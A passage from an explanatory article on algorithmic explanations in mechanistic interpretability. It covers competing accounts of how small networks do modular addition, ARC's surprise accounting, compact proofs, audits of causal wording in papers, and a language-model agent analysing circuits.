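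Congruity relies on linear similarity, so it may miss a shared procedure that two models represent in very different ways. A researcher must also find the circuits first, to know which parts are safe to change. A high score does not identify the shared procedure, so a programmer could not implement it from the result.

### Choosing between rivals

An author can deal with most of these problems by following three steps:

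1. Name the rival procedures, including at least one that gives the same outputs.
2. State which alignment maps are allowed, before looking at the scores.
3. Find an input or an intervention on which the rivals make different predictions, and run it.

Explanations X and Y both map each variable to one neuron with one threshold, so the class of maps is clear. They give P the same value when the inputs are equal and different values when exactly one input is 1. We can therefore test them against each other by running the circuit on 1, 1 but giving P its activation from 0, 1. According to X, P changes from 0 to 1 while Q stays at 0, so the output becomes 1. According to Y, P is 0 on both inputs, so the output stays at 0.

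The what-then-where results for this network favour Y. All 12 perfect placements use Q for AND or NAND, and none uses P for either. But those interventions ran on the whole network, while X and Y describe a circuit that leaves out two of the network's six hidden neurons, so the direct experiment would still be worthwhile.

Sometimes no permitted experiment can distinguish between two candidate algorithms. If they make the same prediction for every input and intervention at the chosen level of detail, the author can present them as one explanation in two notations. If their predictions differ but nobody can yet test the difference, the author should report both algorithms and claim only that the network carries out the steps they share.

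## Modular addition: an explanation and its revisions

The best-specified algorithmic explanation of a trained network concerns modular addition, and later researchers have corrected part of it. Modular addition, written (a + b) mod n, means adding two whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, dividing the sum by n and keeping the remainder. A 12-hour clock does this with n = 12, since three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. With n = 59, there are only 3,481 pairs of inputs, so a researcher can check a claim about the network on every pair.

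### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition mod 113, using 30% of the pairs. The model soon memorised these, but it took about 10,000 passes through the data to get the other pairs right, a delay known as grokking. They claimed that the finished model follows this procedure:

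1. Place each number on a circle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/n. The number a becomes the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)).
2. Add the two angles, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. Do this at several frequencies and add up the scores to get the logit of c.

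The frequency is the number of times the numbers from 0 to n − 1 go round the circle. For n = 59 and k = 1, each number is 6.1° further round than the last, and the sum of 50 and 20 works out as follows:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 305.1° | 0.575 | −0.818 |
| 20 | 122.0° | −0.530 | 0.848 |
| 50 + 20 | 427.1°, the same as 67.1° | 0.389 | 0.921 |
| 11 | 67.1° | 0.389 | 0.921 |

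The cosine in the third row comes from the first identity: 0.575 × (−0.530) − (−0.818) × 0.848 = 0.389. The sum lands on 11, which scores 1, but 10 and 12 are only 6.1° away and score 0.994, so a little noise could change the answer. Adding a second frequency, k = 17, helps because it puts 11 and 12 about 104° apart, which makes the total for 12 only 0.76 out of a possible 2. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 4 and 18, with 1.73, and further frequencies can lower their scores too.

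Nanda and colleagues found evidence for this procedure in the weights. The model's vectors for the numbers contained only six of the 56 possible frequencies to any significant degree, and later parts of the model used five of these (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The matrix from the MLP neurons to the logits can be described almost entirely by ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

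The activations also fitted the explanation. Along each of the ten directions, a multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' combined output. A weighted sum of the five scores cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Single-frequency formulas that included products such as cos(wa)cos(wb) described 433 of the 512 individual neurons well.

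Nanda and colleagues then used ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's output halved the loss, and removing them made the model do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

Because the explanation identified the frequencies the model used, researchers could also measure how much the model relied on them at each stage of training. The procedure took shape between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, before the sudden improvement on unseen pairs known as grokking. Grokking had looked abrupt only because the test score didn't show this gradual change.

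The explanation was least detailed about how the network carries out step 2. The identities require multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Nanda and colleagues attributed this multiplication to the attention and MLP layers together, but a ReLU neuron only adds up its inputs and sets negative totals to zero.

### Adding the points instead

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the Clock and proposed an alternative, the Pizza. It also begins with points on circles, but it adds the two points as vectors instead of adding their angles. Two standard identities show what this does:

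cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2)

sin x + sin y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) sin((x + y)/2)

With x = wa and y = wb, the sum of the two points is

2 cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The bracket is a point on the circle, so its length is 1, and the whole vector has length 2|cos(w(a−b)/2)|. The line it lies on depends only on a + b, and its length depends only on a − b. For example, 35 + 35 and 50 + 20 both make 70, so at k = 1 their vectors lie on the same line through the centre, though on opposite sides. The vector for 35 + 35 has length 2. The vector for 50 + 20 has length 0.053, because 50 and 20 are almost opposite each other on the circle, and is easily lost in noise.

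The line is at half the angle of the answer, so the network still has to double it. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can compute absolute values easily. Using this approximation twice, the second time with the circle turned by 45°, gives a score of about

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

At k = 1 alone, this recipe scores 12 slightly higher than 11 as the answer to 50 + 20, because the approximation is rough. Adding the scores from k = 3, 17 and 44, the frequencies that one of Zhong's networks used, gives 11. The numbers 50 and 20 are further from opposite at k = 17 and k = 44 than at k = 1.

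The Clock's score has no factor that depends on a − b, so the two procedures make different predictions. Zhong and colleagues tested these predictions on two one-layer transformers trained on addition mod 59, one with ordinary attention and one that gave every position the same fixed weight.

| Measurement | Clock predicts | Pizza predicts | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
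| Distance irrelevance (near 0 if a − b determines the logit of the right answer) | High | Low | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of a logit's response to small changes in a's vector and in b's | Low | High | 99% | 33% |
| Accuracy when the network keeps only one circle | Same for every a − b | Low when a and b are nearly opposite | Zero at some values of a − b | No dependence on a − b |

Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with fixed attention used the Pizza and the other used the Clock. When they kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits. The Clock formula still explained 75%, so a formula for the wrong procedure can fit quite well.

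Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention grew, the measurements switched fairly sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Many networks fitted neither account. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In others the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

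### One procedure for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one procedure. They started from what each neuron in the first MLP layer receives, before the ReLU. In nearly every case this was close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed angles, called phases, that differ between neurons. They call this a simple neuron. It contains no products, which seems to contradict the earlier finding of terms such as cos(wa)cos(wb). Part of the explanation is that Nanda's team fitted the neurons' output after the ReLU, and the ReLU itself creates such terms.

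They named the procedure the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Since 59 is prime, it cannot be split into smaller factors as 91 can be split into 7 and 13. Instead, each frequency puts the numbers in a different order round the circle. At k = 17, the neighbours of 11 are 4 and 18, so a neuron that responds most strongly when the answer is 11 also responds to answers of 4 and 18. Neurons at other frequencies respond to different groups, and the right answer is the number that all the groups share.

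McCracken and colleagues also proved a result about how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and uses the Clock's sum of cosines as its score. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a lead above 0.1m when n = 59, and eight are enough when n = 5,900. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of n, in both kinds of transformer and in networks with only MLP layers. One exception, a network with a single hidden layer and no trainable vectors for the numbers, learned every possible frequency, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

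The evidence covers networks with one to four layers, trained under many settings. In much of this range, the researchers could replace the neurons with fitted formulas without lowering accuracy. When n was 66, which has several divisors, the networks tended to choose frequencies that divide it, as expected from the original theorem.

This is good evidence for what the networks have in common. The differences Zhong and colleagues measured could still be real, because McCracken and colleagues present their procedure as a template that circuits can fill in differently. The template specifies that neurons pick out overlapping groups of candidates, but it doesn't specify how φ and ψ are related, and that relation determines whether the score depends on a − b.

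### The disc in the Clock network

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues challenged the Clock more directly in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong's team had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In each, they examined the inputs to all the first-layer neurons at one frequency, across every pair of numbers. If the Clock network had already added the angles, these inputs should have formed a circle, with one point for each possible sum. Instead they formed a filled disc, as the Pizza predicts. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these inputs.

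They supported this with a theorem that assumes every neuron at a frequency is simple, the phases for a and b have the same distribution, and the phases vary continuously from neuron to neuron. If each neuron has the same phase for both numbers, the neurons together contain only the vector sum of the two points, which gives the disc. If the two phases are independent, the neurons keep both points separately, which gives a torus (a doughnut shape) in four dimensions. The Clock's circle cannot occur in either case. The researchers concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

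The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the neurons are simple. This assumption already rules out the circle, because a sum of one term in a and one term in b can never equal cos(w(a+b)). The measurements therefore matter more than the theorem. The team trained 703 networks of each of four designs: fixed attention, ordinary attention, an MLP that receives the two numbers' vectors added together, and one that receives them side by side. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most strongly. This pair has a = b if the neuron's two phases are equal.

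These pairs clustered near a = b in the two attention designs and the MLP with added vectors, but were spread widely in the MLP with separate vectors. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, where 0 means identical, the two attention designs differed by about 0.02 to 0.03, while ordinary attention and the MLP with separate vectors differed by 0.17 to 0.20. In networks with up to three layers, the first layer usually formed a torus in the MLP with separate vectors and a disc in the other three designs, and later layers moved towards a circle.

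"Nearly the same" fairly describes where the neurons respond most strongly, but it doesn't fit every measurement. On Zhong's measure of how similarly a logit responds to changes in a and b, the distance between the two attention designs was 0.78, which the paper's table labels a very strong difference. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks contain a term in a + b before the ReLU, and they describe attention as a weak source of non-linearity. This could help explain why accuracy in the published Clock network did not depend on a − b when Zhong's team kept a single circle, a result we would not expect from a pure disc.

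### Where the Clock's formula comes from

A calculation shows how much of the disagreement depends on the phases. Suppose each neuron outputs max(0, cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)) and adds this output times cos(wc + φ + ψ) to the logit of c. The table gives the average contribution over many neurons whose phases are spread evenly around the circle.

| Phases in each neuron | Average contribution to the logit of c | Same form as |
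|---|---|---|
| Equal (φ = ψ) | (2/3π) · \|cos(w(a−b)/2)\| · cos(w(a+b−c)) | Pizza |
| Independent | (4/3π²) · cos(w(a+b−c)) | Clock |

A network can therefore produce the Clock's scores without adding any angles before the MLP layer. Its neurons add a cosine in a to a cosine in b, the ReLU creates products, and the averaging removes every term except the one in a + b − c. The recipe with absolute values only approximates the Pizza's formula, which becomes exact when there are enough neurons.

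*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network built with independent phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that trained two-layer networks arrive at independent, evenly spread phases, with each neuron's output phase equal to the sum of its input phases. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that treat both numbers identically, which makes each neuron's two input phases equal, and describes how the neurons' outputs combine as a majority vote. Each neuron gives a noisy signal, and the noise cancels because the phases are balanced.

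The result still has a flaw, which is easiest to see if neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. With equal phases, each frequency then contributes an amount proportional to

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b−c)) = ½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b−c))

The last two terms favour 2a and 2b. For 50 + 20, a network that used every frequency equally would therefore have 41 and 40 as its runners-up, since these are the remainders of 100 and 40. The 2023 accounts did not mention this pattern, but a researcher could look for it in a trained network.

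Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for the Clock's formula in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. They trained MLPs on addition mod 31, with the two numbers as separate inputs, and their checks of the logits pointed to the original Fourier computation rather than the Pizza. This agrees with the calculation for independent phases, so it does not conflict with the finding that first-layer neurons are simple, nor does it restore the claim that a network adds the angles before its MLP neurons act.

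The same experiments show that the components carrying out an algorithm can change while the algorithm stays the same. Ordinary training concentrated the computation in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When Sager and colleagues changed training so that every neuron received a learning signal of the same size, the number rose to about 254. Test accuracy fell by about two percentage points, and a list of active neurons would have changed considerably, but the computation was still the same Fourier procedure.

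### Which commitments survived

The revisions affected the six parts of the original explanation very differently:

| Commitment | Original account (Nanda and colleagues) | After the Pizza account | After the work on simple neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and behaviour | The remainder of a + b, for every pair | Survived, but many other trained networks do not use circles | Survived |
| Intermediate variables | Points on circles, then the cosine and sine of w(a+b) | Circles survived; some networks also carry information about a − b | Circles survived; the terms in a + b appear mostly after the ReLU |
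| Operations | Multiply terms in a by terms in b | Failed for networks with fixed attention | Failed as a general account: neurons mostly add, and the ReLU creates the products |
| Information flow | Attention and the MLP layer combine the numbers, then the output matrix scores each c | Survived, with attention only averaging in some networks | Survived, with the MLP layer doing most of the non-linear work |
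| Steps yield the behaviour | Sum the scores cos(w(a+b−c)) | Needs an extra factor in some networks | The phases determine whether the factor appears |
| Alignment map | Ten directions in the MLP's output, two per frequency | Survived for the original network | Survived for the output; the neurons' inputs need a separate formula |

The account was most clearly wrong about the operation in step 2, and researchers could find the error because the account was specific. Its formula for the logits had no term in a − b, so Zhong and colleagues knew what to measure. Their own account specified what the values should look like after attention, a circle for the Clock and a disc for the Pizza. They also published the networks, so a different team could check the same weights two years later. These experiments could not have refuted a vaguer claim, such as that periodic neurons in the MLP layer perform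 the addition, because it would not have predicted any of their results.

### Multiplication in another notation

Modular multiplication shows how an unsuitable notation can make a simple procedure look complicated. Earlier researchers trained networks to compute (a × b) mod n and found that the networks used every frequency, with no small set standing out. Multiplication seemed to need a different mechanism from addition, and one that was harder to read.

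Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found that the apparent complexity came from listing the numbers in their usual order. Every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 113, and the exponent is called the number's discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms. For example, 9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 17, so 17 has the logarithm 5. Multiplication mod 113 is therefore addition mod 112 with the numbers relabelled.

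Nguyen trained a transformer with the same design and settings as Nanda's and analysed it in both orders:

| Measurement | Usual order | Order of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of frequencies (0 = evenly spread, 1 = fully concentrated) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The weights and activations are the same in both columns. Only the alignment map has changed, from "this vector stands for 9" to "this vector stands for the second power of 3". The new order comes from the task and was not fitted to the network, which matters because a researcher who could reorder the numbers freely might find patterns in noise. Replacing 3 with another suitable number would only rename the frequencies. Networks trained with ten different values of n, from 59 to 113, all had between four and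 seven main frequencies. For n = 113, about 80% of networks trained from different random starting weights showed the same mechanism.

The evidence for the new notation is strong, but Nguyen reports no ablations or interchange interventions, and takes the trigonometric step from the original account of addition. It is still unclear, as it once was for addition, whether the neurons multiply terms or add them before the ReLU. Three of the four main frequencies (2, 8 and 56) divide 112, which fits the later finding that networks trained on addition mod 66 tended to use frequencies that divide 66. The frequency 56 only separates even logarithms from odd ones, which is an exact division into two groups.

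A language model trained on ordinary text may add differently from the small networks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, which uses one mechanism for adding in base 10 to handle months, weekdays and hours of the day. Based on the small networks, one would naturally have guessed that it used a separate circle for each modulus.

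## Deciding how much is explained and wording the claim

The formulas for modular addition describe most of what those small networks do, but leave some of it unexplained, such as 5% of the variance in the logits. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, has one of the strictest standards for how much an author can leave out and still call a behaviour explained. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 but did not succeed.

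Both of these networks have to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest network ARC analysed for this task has ten parameters and receives only two numbers, so it has to find the position of the smaller one.

### A network with ten parameters

The network reads x₀ and then x₁, and updates two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, after each number. Both start at zero. ARC first rescaled the neurons so that their input weights became 1 and −1, which does not change the outputs. When the network reads a number x, the neurons become

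h₁ ← max(0, x − p·h₁ + q·h₂)

h₂ ← max(0, −x + r·h₁ − s·h₂)

where p and s are between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1. At the end, h₁ counts in favour of position 0 and h₂ in favour of position 1. The lead of position 1 is B·h₂ − A·h₁, where A and B are positive numbers that combine the four output weights.

The procedure is easiest to follow when p, q, r and s are all 1 and A equals B. Suppose the numbers are 3 and 5. After the network reads the 3, h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 0. After it reads the 5, h₁ is 5 − 3 = 2, and h₂ is 0 because −5 + 3 is negative, so the network picks position 0, where the 3 is. In general, the final value of h₁ is the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and that of h₂ is the amount by which the first exceeds the second. ARC built this version by hand, and it always picks the correct position.

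The trained network's weights are slightly different. Its output follows a different linear formula in each of six regions:

| First number | Second number | Active neurons | Lead of position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above r·x₀ | h₁ | A(p·x₀ − x₁), always negative |
| Positive | Between p·x₀ and r·x₀ | Both | (Ap + Br)·x₀ − (A + B)·x₁ |
| Positive | Below p·x₀ | h₂ | B(r·x₀ − x₁), always positive |
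| Negative | Above s·x₀ | h₁ | A(q·x₀ − x₁), always negative |
| Negative | Between q·x₀ and s·x₀ | Both | (Aq + Bs)·x₀ − (A + B)·x₁ |
| Negative | Below q·x₀ | h₂ | B(s·x₀ − x₁), always positive |

When only one neuron is active, the answer is always right. All pairs of nearly equal numbers fall in the two regions where both neurons are active, and there the network is reliable only if x₀ and x₁ have equal coefficients. In the trained network, the coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048. If the numbers come from a standard normal distribution, this difference puts about 1 pair in 13,000 on the wrong side of the boundary, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured. The explanation therefore predicts how often the network fails and that every failure involves two nearly equal numbers.

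### Surprise accounting

ARC uses a method it calls surprise accounting to judge whether such an explanation is complete. The method measures how surprising a behaviour remains after it has been explained. The total surprise is the surprise of the explanation itself, meaning how many things had to work out for no apparent reason, plus the surprise of the behaviour given the explanation. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads.

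ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates this with an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, the surprise is 256 bits, one for each possible combination of inputs.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is usually TRUE | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
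| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so one of them must be TRUE. The full explanation depends on the pattern of NOT gates, but that pattern saves almost nothing by itself. A researcher who found only the pattern would have a correct observation about the circuit but hardly any explanation of its behaviour.

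For the ten-parameter network, ARC counted 14 bits for checking the signs of all ten weights and whether four of them exceed 1 in size. It added 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions with one active neuron, and about 22 for the near-equality in the other two. The total is about 40 bits. (The first 14 checks already settle the next four, so 36 would also be defensible.)

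ARC calls an understanding full when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. It thinks a total surprise of 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. This is a judgement, since ARC did not measure the optimisation directly.

### The network with 432 parameters

The larger network has 16 hidden neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. It has far too many linear regions to check one by one, so ARC looked for neurons with simple roles. One neuron roughly holds the largest number so far, ignoring the most recent. Another holds how much the most recent number raises that maximum. Three more hold related maxima, two of which leave out one earlier number. These quantities are useful because the maximum drops to the second-largest number only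 when the largest is left out.

ARC's researchers extended this idea and built a network by hand that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima. It is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 hidden neurons, while the trained network has 16, and the researchers could not match most of those 16 to any neuron in the handmade network. They had found simple roles for five of the 16, and most of the other eleven have dense connections.

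The hand-built network meets most of the six commitments, since it has named variables, exact operations and a stated flow, and anyone can run it. But it lacks an alignment map for most of the trained network. In Craver's terms, it is a "how-possibly" model. It also makes about a fifth as many mistakes as the trained network, so it cannot account for most of that network's errors.

ARC's second, more practical test is to deduce a network's accuracy from its weights and compare the result with an estimate from random examples that uses the same amount of computation. For the ten-parameter network, a handful of operations gave an estimate that random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of examples to match. ARC would consider matching random sampling on the 432-parameter network a major breakthrough.

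Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) have since beaten random sampling on another kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, they estimated the average output of MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, in some cases more than 100 times as efficiently as sampling. But these networks had random weights and had learned no task, so they contained no learned procedure to describe. A method can therefore do well on ARC's second test without producing an algorithmic explanation. ARC accepts something close to this, describing its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability".

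### Compact proofs of performance

Another standard is whether an explanation makes it easier to prove that the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to.

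Trying all 16.8 million inputs proves exactly how accurate a network is, but involves no understanding of it. Gross and colleagues used the procedure to write shorter proofs:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path from input to output separately, and check each exhaustively | 34 million | 95.3% |
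| Also use the way attention grows with the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee gets weaker because a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. If the weights deviate slightly from the stated procedure, the proof must allow for all the deviations combining in the most harmful way, even if they nearly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to compact proofs.

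ARC thinks it makes guarantees unworkable for large networks. It proposes instead assuming that there is no further structure until someone finds some, as one might estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros without being able to prove it. An ARC researcher applied this approach to the same task, and the estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. However, a later discovery can overturn such an estimate, but not a proof.

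*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that compact proofs can grade explanations however researchers found them. Trying every input gives the strongest guarantee, so an author has to report the length of the proof as well as the strength of its guarantee. Both standards also need a formal description of the inputs and of what counts as a right answer, which is available for sorting or arithmetic but not for most of what a language model does. Without such a description, authors can still follow the same principle by reporting how much of the behaviour depends on parts they have not explained.

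### Behaviours without a short procedure

Some behaviours may not have a short procedure behind them. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes an influential account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". In this account, a small share of neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as results between 200 and 290, or those that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.

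Suppose a model has to add 47 and 38. One neuron raises the logits of answers from 80 to 89, a second raises those of multiples of five, and a third raises those of odd numbers. Only 85 is in all three groups, so it gets the highest logit, although no neuron has carried a 1 or counted up. The networks for modular addition combine overlapping groups of candidates in a similar way.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) sorts these neurons by the kind of pattern (a range, a remainder, a digit pattern or an exact value) and by whether the pattern applies to one of the numbers, both or the result. In three Llama models, the same neurons tended to follow the same heuristics whether the problem was in symbols, words or code, though the agreement was weaker for division.

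The heuristics may also be parts of a more orderly mechanism. *Modular Arithmetic* presents evidence that language models process the digits of a number in separate circuits. A neuron that responds to results with a remainder of 4 after division by 5 responds to results that end in 4 or 9, so it may belong to the circuit for the units digit. A neuron that responds to results from 200 to 290 may belong to the circuits for higher digits. The evidence for this link is a small exploratory analysis, but the link can be tested. If it is real, changing only the units digits inside the model should affect the first neuron but not the second. Even then, the model may not carry digits as a pupil does, and the low scores for the carry variable on the MIB benchmark give some reason to doubt that it does.

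A set of input-specific rules can still be an algorithm. *Position* (2025), which calls for more research on the algorithms inside generative AI, requires only that the set be finite, so a set of two hundred rules can qualify. The rules count as an algorithmic explanation if they meet the same six commitments as any other procedure. For a set of rules, that includes stating when each rule applies, which outputs it affects and by how much, and what happens when rules conflict.

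"The model uses a bag of heuristics" states none of this. It names a kind of explanation without giving one.

A long list of rules should also be shorter than a list of answers, unless nothing shorter exists. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, with 199 possible sums. If every sum is considered equally likely beforehand, the answers carry about 76,000 bits of surprise without an explanation. A table of all 10,000 answers removes that surprise but takes just as many bits to state. Rules that narrow every answer to the right group of ten leave about 33,000 bits, so they are worth having if they take less than 43,000 bits to state, but they still leave a lot unexplained. ARC accepts even a lookup table as an explanation when no alternative has a lower total of explanation length and remaining surprise, as may happen when a network has memorised unrelated facts.

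Finding that a model uses heuristics does not rule out that it also uses an exact procedure. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests which of several explanations best predicts how models compare quantities, using both the models' answers and distributed alignment search. Heuristics predicted best, but the paper acknowledges that a model may contain both heuristics and exact computation, and that its tests do not identify a single algorithm. "The model uses these heuristics" is therefore a safer claim than "the model does not really add".

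### Do published claims match their evidence?

Two audits from 2026 compared the claims in interpretability papers with the methods used. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, whose three rungs, from lowest to highest, are association (does A tend to occur with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and the counterfactual (for this particular input, would B have been different if A had been?). They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and placed both the wording and the method of each claim on the ladder.

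Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% were worded on a higher rung than the method used. Some researchers, for example, trained a probe (a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations) and wrote that the model "encodes" the property. Others used activation patching to find a circuit and called it "the circuit", as if it were the only one, despite the evidence that different searches find different components.

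The figure is rough. The papers were not a random sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 63%. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, assigned the labels under human supervision. When seven models labelled the same claims with a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The scheme also ignores hedging, so "may encode" counts as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

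The scheme is also inconsistent. The labelling instructions put "encodes" on the highest rung and interchange interventions on the middle one, while the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors puts "encodes" on the lowest rung and interchange interventions on the highest. Authors should therefore say what they changed in the experiment and what happened as a result, rather than rely on the name of a rung.

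The second audit, in Lin and Liu's *Position* (2026), a different paper with the same short title, checked whether papers stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. Activation patching, for instance, assumes that the inserted value does not switch on a normally dormant pathway. None of the ten papers they checked had a section listing such assumptions; six discussed them in part and four not at all. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person assessed them. They also report that none of a further 30 papers had such a section, but the assessors had only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen a section in the main text, and this result adds very little.

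Their recommendations are still sensible. They advise authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, test at least one of them or state what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

Vague claims make disagreements harder to settle. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

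Neither audit checks whether a claim specifies an operation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance (the behaviour depends on it) from its causal role (what it does). In the paper's example from zebra finch research, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the region. The sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to derive predictions from the operation they propose, including which quantities should stay the same.

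In practice, an author can often match the wording to the evidence by choosing the right verb:

- After training a probe: "the carry can be read from the activations after block 5".
- After ablation: "the answer depends on this head".
- After path patching: "this layer uses that head's output".
- After interchange interventions: "changing this activation changes the answer as a change of carry would".

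"Computes" should wait until the author has stated a rule and tested it on inputs where other plausible rules would give different results.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now write fluent explanations of other networks, so it is more important to separate the evidence from the prose. Haklay and colleagues built a research agent from Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, and gave it six tasks for which researchers had already published circuits. The agent received the list of components and had to work out what each one did, using tools for activation patching and viewing attention. It ran about 14 experiments per component. A second language model then compared its explanations with the published ones.

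The agent's results were competitive with the human analyses. But when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects, it recited the classes of attention head, their layers and numbers, and their roles, without running any experiments. During the analysis it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms.

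The recitation contains mistakes, written in the same careful style as the correct entries. It lists head 1.4 as a duplicate-token head, although this head isn't among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. It also gives head 2.2 two different roles.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent was relying on memory by mixing its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed at moderate noise levels but fell substantially once scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. Memory alone therefore does not explain its success, though it may have helped at lower noise levels. On another task, tracking which object is in which box, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one without seeing any results.

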